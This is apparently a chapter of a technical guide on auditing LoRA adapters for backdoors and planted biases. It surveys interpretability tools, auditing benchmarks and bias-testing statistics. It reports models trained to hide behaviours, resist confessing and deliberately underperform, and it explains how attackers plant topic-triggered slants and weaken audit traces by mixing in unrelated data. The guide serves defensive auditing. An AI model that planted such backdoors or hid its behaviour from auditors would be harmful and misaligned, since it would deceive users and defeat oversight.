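A user can't tell what an adapter does from a weight detector's high score. Several newer methods are designed to describe in words what the adapter has learned. Most of them use activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, such as the vector that represents each token after each layer.

Someone vetting an adapter has an advantage over someone auditing a stranger's complete model, because the base model is available without the adapter. The user can run both on the same text and subtract:

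δ = h_adapted − h_base

Here h is one token's vector at one layer. Subtracting cancels out whatever the two models compute alike, so δ shows only the adapter's effect. This also works on a merged model if the user has the right base. But if the backdoor is in the base model, both models have it, and most of it will cancel out too.

### Activation differencing

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that δ can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even when it is computed on unrelated text. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary text, recorded δ at the middle layer, and averaged it over the samples at each token position.

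Averaging over many texts makes it possible to detect a small effect that is present in all of them. Suppose fine-tuning on recipes shifts the activation at every token by 0.2 along a "cooking" direction, while other differences vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 2. The shift is too small to detect in a single text. Over 10,000 texts, the random part of the average shrinks to about 2/√10,000 = 0.02, a tenth of the shift.

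Minder and colleagues read the average difference in three ways. The logit lens lists the tokens whose scores the difference raises most, as described earlier for an update's output directions. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that has the model repeat words, and records which word comes next. Steering adds a multiple of the difference at every token while the model answers ordinary questions, which pushes the answers towards the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope's top words included "stocks" and "options". When they steered a model that had learned a preference for cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cats and coffee.

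They tested this on 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents. An AI agent received the activation results and could send five prompts to both the base and the fine-tuned model. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, and for 82% when it could send no prompts. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activation results did so for only 39%. The agent with activation results and five prompts got the details mostly right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without activation results.

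### Why the trace appears and what weakens it

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its errors by favoring baking in every context. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the corresponding part of the base model's activations. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of the three got better at predicting unrelated text, as one would expect if the trace was overfitting.

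Adding varied data should therefore weaken the trace, and it did when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into a fixed set of 40,000 documents about a false fact. As few as 4,000 ordinary samples weakened the trace substantially. With 40,000 ordinary samples, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the subject and little else. The mixing sometimes also made models learn the false facts less firmly, as in a small Llama model where 4,000 ordinary samples removed nearly all of the trace.

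This makes backdoors hard to find, because poisoned examples are usually a small minority, such as the 4% in Lelle's injection filter. All of that filter's training examples shared the stated task, so the average difference would probably show that the adapter deals with prompt injections, which the user already knows. The trigger is also unlikely to appear in 10,000 random texts. Zhong and Raghunathan similarly argue that activation methods in general often need text that resembles the unknown training data.

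Activation differencing is better suited to finding an undisclosed subject that appears in much of the training data. For example, the user should investigate if the results for an adapter meant to sort email are full of words about elections.

### Models that answer questions about activations

A list of favoured words takes some interpretation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer plain-language questions about activations instead. An activation oracle is a copy of the base model with an adapter of its own. The user puts placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, adds an activation vector v from the suspect model to each one, and then asks a question such as what the text is about. The addition follows this rule:

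h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's vector. The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so the oracle can take activations, or differences between activations, of any size. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. None of the activations came from a fine-tuned model.

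They then gave the oracles differences from six models trained on half ordinary chat and half bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The results averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as Minder and colleagues' method and slightly better than agents that could only chat with the models. On this evidence, when half of the training data is unrelated, an auditor can still often find the subject of the other half, but can learn little else about it.

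The oracles also make many mistakes. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle will usually give an answer even when it has little evidence.

Another difficulty, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that an oracle may reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that text alone, which would reveal nothing about what the suspect model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with models that had learned facts about invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, so the oracle couldn't find the answer in it. On the open models, the oracle answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained model, so it was reading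 a little of the learned information. Using the difference between the adapted and base models' activations should reduce the problem, because both models process the same prompt.

### Adapters that make a model describe itself

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) attach a second adapter that makes the adapted model describe what the first one changed. To train it, they made 4,660 adapters, each of which made the model bring up a particular topic only if the message began with a certain code. They trained the second adapter to name the topic when asked, whichever of the 4,660 it was combined with.

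On 100 new adapters for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the second adapter's answers scored an average of 4.76 on a scale of 1 to 5. The adapted models scored 1.21 when asked directly. The second adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, so it could be used to identify what a backdoor did without activating the backdoor.

But when Goel and colleagues trained another version to report the trigger code, it failed on all 100 test adapters for each of five models. They suggest that finding the trigger may be harder than identifying the behaviour, much as someone can read a program and see what it does after a correct password without being able to work out the password. The method also worked only on the kind of behaviour it was trained on. The version that named hidden topics scored 1.25 on adapters trained on news stories.

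Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, generalised the approach by using larger models and more varied behaviours. They trained their main version using about 600 fine-tuned models in six categories, including backdoors and harmful role-play, then added a second stage of training that favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. Model size mattered most. In the Qwen 3 family, accuracy on new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 38% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77% with 14 billion.

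They also tried the method on nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, although the method's training set contained nothing similar. Over repeated attempts, it identified the compliance at least once in seven of the nine models. It never mentioned the cipher, so it again found the behaviour but not its trigger.

False reports are the main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to models without the behaviours it had learned to report, it tended to describe those behaviours anyway. In one test, two models hid their abilities by deliberately doing badly. The adapter reported this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of its answers about them, and in 15.8% of its answers about other models that weren't doing it. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is hiding its abilities, raising a 1% chance to about 2%.

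The training dataset can help if it is available. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, use it to train a self-report adapter for one particular model. The self-report adapter detected all seven hidden behaviours they planted and made about half as many false reports as Shenoy and colleagues' method. This approach suits a company checking an adapter it trained itself, but is less suitable for a stranger's adapter because the publisher may have left the poisoned examples out of the published dataset.

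### Turning the weights into words

*LoRAcles* describes models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. The largest training set contained about 100,000 adapters, each trained on a few ordinary documents. According to the paper, this was the first tool with any real success at naming triggers based on meaning, such as a topic. It still reports false findings, and it detects only the most prominent changes, so it may miss a backdoor trained on a few dozen examples.

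Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, compared reading an adapter's weights with running the adapter. They tried to recover instructions from documents that had been turned into adapters. The best method that used only weights recovered about 23%. A small writing adapter trained to run on top of the suspect one recovered 39–44%. Recovery fell below 2% when they attached the wrong adapter in place of the suspect one, so the recovered text came from the suspect adapter.

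However, the training behind those results had stored the documents in the adapters. Most adapters are trained on example answers, without any written description of their behaviour. From adapters trained this way, the writing adapters recovered only 1–2% of the instructions.

In a simpler experiment, Swadha and colleagues then trained two adapters to play a text-based household game with one pointless habit each, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. An AI agent played the game with the base and adapted models and looked for differences. It correctly identified the habit in 10 of 12 sessions, without using the tools it had for viewing the models' internals. However, the adapted models showed their habits in more than 80% of ordinary games, so the agent didn't need to find a trigger.

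### Blind tests of auditors

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to compare auditing tools. Each is Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. They trained each behaviour into the model with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, then trained a second adapter to stop the model from disclosing it, and merged the two.

The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the model and, in most tests, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran each test 16 times per model.

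| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many openings from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% on the same benchmark for their introspection adapter, and 44% for the best tool that reads or changes activations. They report 53% for the next-best tool overall, but the table shows 58.0% for text continuation, so the adapter's lead may be only one point.

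Small differences between published scores mean little. The model card *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b* reports a peak score of 48.2% for one of the weight readers, but warns that describing the correct answers more loosely raises the score by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

How Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models affected auditors' success more than most of the tools did. Half of the models learned from documents describing the behaviour, and half from conversations demonstrating it. There were also two versions of the training against confession, one of which explicitly penalised confessing. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination (documents without the penalty) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations with it). On the hardest models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and most made the results worse. A separate analysis, *svd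 on weight differences for model auditing*, found that using singular values worked well on models trained on documents but was close to the baseline on those trained on conversations.

Poisoned training data normally contains examples of a behaviour, not descriptions of it, so a backdoored adapter is probably more like the cases in the harder half of the benchmark.

Tools that read activations did help in some cases. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder (which splits activations into features that people can interpret) and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder's features concerned AI policy, which gave the auditor a topic to ask about.

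In another behaviour, much like a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from one company and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read activations helped. But when the auditor had the model write the user's turns, it wrote users who said they worked for that company. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. The Microsoft scanner described earlier starts in much the same way. This step needs no special equipment, and anyone testing a chat adapter can add it to their probes.

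AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the auditor always makes ten guesses. An auditor that would make ten plausible accusations against any clean adapter wouldn't score lower for it. These success rates are therefore little help in judging how far to trust an accusation against an adapter that may be clean.

Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues recount a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In another, chatting with the models was not enough for auditors to spot those that deliberately did badly.

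### Linear probes

A linear probe is one of the simplest ways to read activations. It multiplies each number in a token's vector h by a fixed weight, adds the products to get w·h, and compares the total with a threshold.

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) applied this to models with backdoors. The researchers set w to the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting texts, for example ones in which it answers "yes" and "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They didn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. The best probes predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, when the model was about to misbehave.

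Like the monitors described earlier, such a probe reacts only to triggered inputs, so it can't show in advance that an adapter is safe. The researchers also cautioned that the signal might be so clear because of how they planted the backdoors.

Later evidence is less encouraging, although it comes from a different problem. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten detection methods, including probes, failed to reliably identify the models that deliberately did badly in the exercise. AuditBench doesn't settle the matter because none of its 13 tool set-ups includes a linear probe.

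A user with the base model can also compare such a direction between the two models without using any trigger. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and found that it moved further in five backdoored adapters than in a clean one.

### Would a careful attacker's adapter be as easy to read?

Researchers usually train a test model on one behaviour until it appears reliably, which tends to leave a strong trace in the model's internals. Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be unrealistically easy to interpret. In their tests, ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. An attacker who knows this could mix unrelated data into the training set to weaken the trace, and would lose little if the backdoor still worked.

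Many adapters are trained for narrow tasks, such as sorting emails or summarising medical notes, and Minder and colleagues could still partly detect traces in models trained for a specific field. But these traces mainly help to confirm the stated task, because a backdoor can be a minor part of even a narrow adapter's training data.

Goel and colleagues' method provides a better reply, since the behaviours it uncovered appeared only with a trigger. The introspection adapter also succeeded on many models trained to conceal what they had learned. Still, a large share of the training data for Goel and colleagues' adapters was about the hidden topic, and nobody had trained those adapters to resist being read. The results on the hardest AuditBench models suggest that models can be trained to resist, and Sheshadri and colleagues did this with a fairly ordinary training method. Qin and colleagues'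 failure to find realistic triggers, even when they knew what the backdoor did, also suggests that resistance is possible.

For now, if the comparison reveals a suspicious behaviour and the user confirms it, that is useful evidence against the adapter. Finding nothing is weak evidence in its favour, especially for backdoors planted with a few dozen examples, which are hard to read from the internals even when the attacker hasn't tried to hide them.

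### When it is worth the cost

Activation differencing takes little enough compute to try on almost any chat adapter. Using five tokens from each of 10,000 texts means processing 50,000 tokens per model, which takes a modern GPU minutes at most for a model of about 8 billion parameters. Tuning the steering and interpreting the results take longer.

An activation oracle takes more compute to set up. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, to train one for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 90 hours on a newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The same oracle works for every adapter on that base model. Building an introspection adapter requires hundreds of specially trained models, so it makes sense only for a hub or company that vets many adapters for the same base. A user with a single adapter to vet can look for a published introspection adapter. Shenoy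 and colleagues have released theirs, but it works only with the base model it was trained for.

The user should also run each tool on the clean reference adapters and, where possible, on the base model alone. If a tool reports the same hidden behaviour for all of them, the finding is probably false. The references can also make a real difference easier to see. Swadha and colleagues found that adapters for different skills were mostly alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88. After they subtracted what the adapters had in common, 73% of an adapter's top 40 words appeared in its own instructions, up from 40%. Subtracting the references' average activation difference from the candidate's might help in the same way.

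The user should then test any suspicious description by running the adapter, because the description could be made up. If an oracle's description mentions a hotel chain, the user would add the names of hotel chains to urgent emails and count the errors.

Comparing internals is most useful for an adapter that writes free text in a high-stakes setting, where the possible harmful behaviours are too varied to list. If an adapter only answers "urgent" or "routine", the user already knows what a harmful answer would look like but not what triggers it, and running more behavioural probes is usually a better use of the time.

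## Finding hidden biases in an adapter

Each mistake caused by a hidden bias looks like an ordinary error, so the bias shows up only when someone counts many answers. A tester who finds one should work out where it came from. If the base model already had the bias, switching to another adapter may not help. If the bias came from the adapter's training data, an honest publisher may be able to correct the data and retrain. If someone planted it, the user should reject the adapter and distrust the publisher's other work.

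### Bias the base model already had

An adapter trained to make a model less biased may leave much of the bias in place. Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, tested this on Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, an older open model. They collected toxic or stereotyped completions of prompts about gender and sexual orientation, had another model write five harmless alternatives to each, and trained on the alternatives. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions, but LoRA at the lowest ranks left most of them. Higher ranks came closer to full fine-tuning. The low-rank models' next-word predictions also stayed closest to the original model's.

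Das and colleagues then trained models to classify texts as positive or negative after removing some of the examples with one of those labels. The table gives the accuracy gap between the two labels, in percentage points, at one of the imbalance levels they tried.

| Training | GPT-2, film reviews | GPT-2, short statements | OPT 1.3B, film reviews | OPT 1.3B, short statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
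| LoRA, rank 2 | 7.8 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

Low-rank adapters clearly did worse on GPT-2, but rank made little difference on OPT. The pattern was irregular even on GPT-2. At another level of imbalance, the gap on film reviews was 10.3 points at rank 64 and 11.2 after full fine-tuning. The experiments were generally single runs, so some of these differences may be chance. The groups were also kinds of text, not groups of people. The table shows how well a model learns a label it has seen less often, which is not a direct measure of social bias.

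Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two language models (Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B) and two image models. The tasks included detecting hate speech against different religions, races, genders and sexualities, and judging age or gender from photographs of people of different races. They repeated the classification experiments with five random seeds.

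They found no consistent pattern of LoRA treating groups less fairly. It did so in some cases, depending on the base model. With the smaller image model, LoRA had lower accuracy on the worst-served racial group and a larger difference in error rates between groups. Neither problem appeared with the larger image model. Rank had little effect once it was high enough for the model to do the task. Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, likewise found no systematic loss of fairness in three other image models, using photographs of aircraft, birds and everyday objects from six regions of the world.

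Both results can hold because the experiments used adapters for different purposes. In the toxicity experiment, the adapter was meant to change biased behaviour, so an adapter that learned too little left the bias in place. Ding and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that don't teach fairness and looked for side effects. They also raised LoRA's rank where necessary so that it matched full fine-tuning on the task. An adapter that has learned the task as well as a fully fine-tuned model is less likely to differ from it in other ways.

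The learning rate may explain much of the remaining disagreement. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, and Das and colleagues give only one rate for their toxicity experiment. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on a classifier for unsafe prompts, with 15 runs each. With a learning rate chosen for each method, accuracy was 84.45% for LoRA and 84.07% for full fine-tuning. LoRA gained 1.88 points from the change in rate, and its results varied only a third as much from run to run.

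That study measured accuracy, not bias, but *BA-DPO* (2026) reports a similar result for bias. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and can amplify a bias in those preferences. In a model with half a billion parameters, a rank-32 LoRA adapter trained at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning amplified a gender-related bias to 0.95 and 0.99 on two measures, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for full fine-tuning. A corrected version of the training removed 93% and 84% of the bias with LoRA, and 90% and 79% with full fine-tuning.

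This was one run on one very small model, and neither study repeated the toxicity experiment, so the learning rate is a plausible but unproven explanation. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that low-rank updates are inherently unable to remove a bias. The rank in the configuration file is a poor guide to whether an adapter described as "debiased" works, so the only good check is to measure the bias with and without the adapter.

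A company that trains its own adapter can also make fairness part of the training objective. Sukumaran and colleagues minimise

J = L + λ Σ (L_g − L̄)²

L is the usual loss, which measures the model's errors over all examples. L_g is the average loss for group g, L̄ is the mean of the group losses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, the penalty is λ × (0.04 + 0.04), or 0.08λ. If both have a loss of 0.4, the penalty is zero. In most of the experiments, training with this penalty was fairer than plain LoRA, though it sometimes slightly reduced overall accuracy. The method did not always need a high rank.

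### Bias picked up from the training data

Harmless training data can still change how a model treats different groups. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) trained four popular chat models on two widely used sets of ordinary conversations. They used LoRA, prompt tuning, P-tuning and IA3, which trains a few vectors to rescale some of the model's internal values. They discarded the models that training had broken and tested the remaining 235.

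Their fairness test was a shortened version of BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". A second version of the text supplies the answer. For the version without clues, the bias score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name someone − 1)

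Suppose a model gets 100 such questions, answers "unknown" to 60, and picks someone in the other 40. If 30 of those 40 picks match the stereotype, the score is 0.4 × (2 × 30/40 − 1) = 0.2. A score of 0 means no slant, and 1 means every answer follows the stereotype.

LoRA and IA3 generally disturbed fairness less than the two prompt-based methods, which more often reduced the models' accuracy on the benchmark. The base models differed greatly before any training. Qwen 2.5 correctly answered "unknown" 95% of the time and had a bias score of 0.03, while Gemma did so 28% of the time and scored 0.23. An adapter for Gemma could therefore look badly biased even if it had added no bias. Taraghi and colleagues warn that averages hide damage to particular categories. Sexual orientation and nationality were among the most sensitive, so a tester should look at each category separately.

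Slanted training data has a stronger effect. Ding and colleagues trained adapters to translate into English from Turkish, which has no separate words for "he" and "she". Both language models produced a balanced mix when half of the English translations in the training data followed gender stereotypes about jobs and half went against them, but they followed the stereotypes when all of the translations did. The models picked up the bias under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, though Llama 2 picked up somewhat less of it under LoRA.

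Someone who read that dataset line by line might have found nothing wrong, because each line can be a correct translation. A Turkish sentence about a developer, for example, can correctly become an English sentence about a man. The problem is in the proportions, so checking a dataset for bias requires counting as well as reading, such as counting how often each group appears with each label.

Counting shows what is in the data but not how far its effects will spread. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad advice about a single subject, such as medicine, money or extreme sports. The models then gave harmful answers about unrelated subjects. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause this. A reader of the medical data would have noticed the bad advice but might well have expected the harm to stay within medicine. An ordinary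 slant may not spread in the same way, but the result is a good reason to test an adapter on subjects outside its stated field.

Training data can pass on a trait without containing any reference to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the numbers to remove any reference to the trait and used them to train another copy of the same original model. The second model acquired the same preference. Reading the training data could not have revealed the preference, because the data contained only numbers.

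The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models. Much training data now comes from other models, so a user can check which model produced the publisher's data. If it was a fine-tuned version of the adapter's own base model, the user should ask what that version had been trained to do. The effect is much less of a concern if the data came from an unrelated model, although the text itself may still be slanted in ordinary ways.

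### Bias planted on purpose

An attacker can make a whole topic the trigger for a slant. Yan, Yadav and colleagues introduced this attack in 2024 and called it virtual prompt injection. The attacker instructs a capable model to answer questions about a topic with a slant, such as describing a politician negatively, then adds the questions and answers to the training data without the instruction. The trained model behaves as though the instruction were present whenever the topic comes up. In their experiments, 52 such examples, 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%.

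Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared this with other ways of planting a slant. (The first author is not the Das of the toxicity study.) They tried to make Llama 2 7B more negative or more positive about abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden. Two of the five methods used particular words in the prompt to trigger the slant, and the other three used the topic itself. They slanted between 5% and 100% of the training examples. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the untampered model averaged 0.13.

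The table gives averages over the three topics for attacks meant to make the model negative, and over all shares of slanted data for those meant to make it positive.

| Method | Trigger | Negative, 5% slanted | Negative, 100% slanted | Positive, all shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite attack | Several words together | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| EmbedX | Word | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
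| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Preference training (DPO) | Topic | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

Virtual prompt injection was the only method that reliably produced a strong slant from a small share of the data. It also left the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, unchanged at 46%. Its training answers came from GPT-4, while plain fine-tuning and DPO used answers from Llama 2 itself, so better-written answers may explain part of its success.

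Two of the other high figures are less impressive than they look. Plain fine-tuning had almost no effect until every training example was slanted, and a model trained only on hostile answers may have become hostile in general. The study can't rule this out because it measured negativity only on the three topics. The highest single score for DPO, 0.61 on questions about Biden, came from a model so damaged that anyone using it would notice. Its MMLU score had fallen to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

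None of the methods made the model much more positive. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Llama 2 was already favourable to these topics. They also found that it assigned the positive training answers a lower probability than the negative ones, which would make the positive answers harder to learn. The rating scale may also have hidden a positive shift. It ran from no negativity to extreme negativity, so a balanced answer and a gushing one could both score close to zero. The score started at 0.13, so it had almost no room to fall if the model became more positive. A tester looking for hidden advertising needs a scale with neutral in the middle.

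They also tried two defences. CROW trains the model further to stop its internal values from changing abruptly between layers. It did little against virtual prompt injection: average negativity went from 0.37 to 0.39, and the MMLU score fell to 40%. CleanGen compares the suspect model with a clean one during generation and replaces suspicious words with words from the clean model. It cut average negativity to 0.14 without lowering the MMLU score. Its main drawback is having to keep two models in memory. A user with a separate adapter file can largely avoid this, because the clean model is the base model, which is already loaded.

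The paper doesn't state whether its plain fine-tuning and DPO trained all the weights or only an adapter, so its figures can't be taken as results for LoRA. But other work leaves little doubt that adapters can hold a planted bias. For example, the backdoored coding and maths adapters described earlier inserted a company's name into their answers.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, describe a much smaller adapter. They had Gemma 3 12B approve or deny invented mortgage applications, then trained a rank-1 update to one value matrix in one layer, a total of 5,888 numbers, or less than 0.00005% of the model. After training on 500 pairs of applications, the model's approvals depended on whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans, including on new applications with new names. The computing time for training cost less than a dollar.

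An adapter that small would look odd on a public hub, but someone could add the same update to a normal adapter, raising the rank of one matrix by only one. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that so little training was enough because the original model still distinguished the two groups internally and had only learned not to act on the difference.

They also produced a bias without changing any weights. An automated search found instructions that never mentioned race but led the model to approve 37.6% of applications with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. In the other three searches, the gap ranged from about 2 to 22 percentage points. An adapter's repository may include recommended instructions or a chat template with instructions in it. The user should therefore test for bias with the exact instructions they plan to use. If a gap appears, they should repeat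 the tests without the publisher's instructions.

### Measuring a slant with matched pairs

The standard method comes from studies of employers, in which researchers sent out job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. For an adapter, the tester writes pairs of inputs that are identical except for one detail, such as a name, and compares the answers. Any consistent difference must come from that detail. Names can also suggest age, class or region, so it is best to use many names for each group being compared.

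Tripathy and Buckmann's check of the untampered Gemma is a good example to follow. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications using 15 names per group and varied the credit score, income, loan and county from pair to pair. Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, with just the White-associated name approved in 12 and just the Black-associated name in 10. If Gemma favored neither group, a split at least that uneven would happen 83% of the time.

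**How many answers are enough.** Suppose an adapter responds favourably to one group 50% of the time and to another 55% of the time. With separate, unmatched inputs for the two groups, the number of answers needed from each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 per group. A common correction for whole-number counts raises this to about 1,600.

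Smaller gaps take many more answers to detect, because the number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap. From a baseline of 50%, detecting a ten-point gap takes about 380 answers per group, a three-point gap about 4,300 and a one-point gap about 39,000. A test with 100 answers per group would usually miss even the ten-point gap.

Matched pairs can reduce the cost a great deal. If d is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ and δ is the gap between the groups, the number of pairs needed is roughly

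n = 7.84 × d / δ²

Two unrelated answers that are each favourable half the time will differ in half of all pairs. With d = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,570 pairs, almost the same as before. But when only the name changes, most answers stay the same. If 10% of pairs differ, 314 pairs are enough. In the mortgage test, where 1.5% of pairs differed, the result rules out a gap of more than about 0.75 percentage points in either direction, at 95% confidence. Without matching, the margin would have been more than three percentage points.

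These formulas assume each pair is a separate case. Asking the same question 1,600 times shows only how the adapter handles that question, so the tester needs many different situations and names to learn how it treats a group.

When a test finds no difference, the report should also give a range for the true gap. If two groups of 1,600 unmatched answers are both favourable exactly half the time, the true gap could still be as large as about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. A gap of that size may not matter for film recommendations, but it would for loans.

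**Comparing with the base model.** The tester should run the same pairs with and without the adapter. If the base model favours one group by 4 points and the adapted model favours it by 5, most of the bias was there already. To tell whether the adapter added the extra point, the tester has to compare two gaps, each with its own random error, which can take about twice as many pairs as measuring one gap.

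The base model is a useful comparison only if it can do the task. Tripathy and Buckmann mention that an earlier version of Gemma, not yet trained to follow instructions, approved every application regardless of credit score. It treated the two groups equally only because it wasn't assessing the applications. In such cases the tester needs the clean reference adapters described earlier, trained on data with balanced proportions.

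**Separating bias from word preference.** Models can prefer certain words whatever the question, and this can look like bias. Ding and colleagues asked two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 to guess the gender of reviewers from 50,000 reviews that gave no clue. The fully fine-tuned version answered "yes" more than 99% of the time, and the LoRA version answered "no" 99% of the time. If the only question had been whether the reviewer was a man, the two models would have seemed to have opposite biases. Reversing the question, reordering the answer options and replacing the option letters with unusual symbols did not reliably solve the problem. Comparing how likely the model was to write "male" or "female" worked better.

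Matched pairs help here too, since a fixed preference for "yes" affects both halves of a pair equally. That preference can still hide a bias if it is strong enough that the model answers "yes" to both. The model's score for "approve" minus its score for "deny" is a more sensitive measure, because it can shift with the name even when the decision stays the same. This requires access to the scores, which anyone running the adapter on their own machine has.

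Pairs in which both names come from the same group are also useful. If changing the name alters the answer just as often in these pairs, the adapter may be unstable without being biased.

**Choosing what to compare.** Two reasonable definitions of fairness can give opposite results. Suppose the email sorter gets 100 emails from each of two groups, and 50 in each group are urgent. It flags 45 urgent emails and 5 routine ones from the first group, and 35 urgent emails and 15 routine ones from the second. It passes a test that compares the total number of emails flagged, because that number is 50 for both groups. But it misses 5 urgent emails from the first group and 15 from the second, so more people in the second group have to wait for urgent help. To detect this, the tester has to know which emails are urgent.

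A tester who checks nine categories of bias, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm if the checks are independent. Any suspicious gap therefore needs a second test on new inputs, as with trigger probes. Ding and colleagues warn that an adapter that treats religions equally and races equally may still treat one combination of the two unfairly, so the tester should include the combinations most likely to matter.

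Free-text answers need to be rated. A second model can do this cheaply, but it may have biases of its own. Replacing names with a neutral placeholder before rating helps. In a test of attitudes to companies, for instance, the rater should not know which company an answer is about. It also helps to have people rate a sample of the same answers.

### A slant on a topic nobody thought to test

General bias benchmarks cover the groups their makers had in mind. The version of BBQ that Taraghi and colleagues used has almost 16,000 questions in nine categories: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, social class and sexual orientation. An adapter that disparages one hotel chain could get a perfect score. Even if a few questions mentioned the chain, they would hardly affect the average. The questions are also multiple choice, and a planted bias may appear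 only when the model writes at length.

Testing every topic thoroughly is also impractical. Looking for a five-point slant on 1,000 topics would take 3.2 million answers, with 1,600 unmatched answers about each topic and another 1,600 about a comparable one. It is more realistic to search widely for large slants and measure precisely on only a few important topics.

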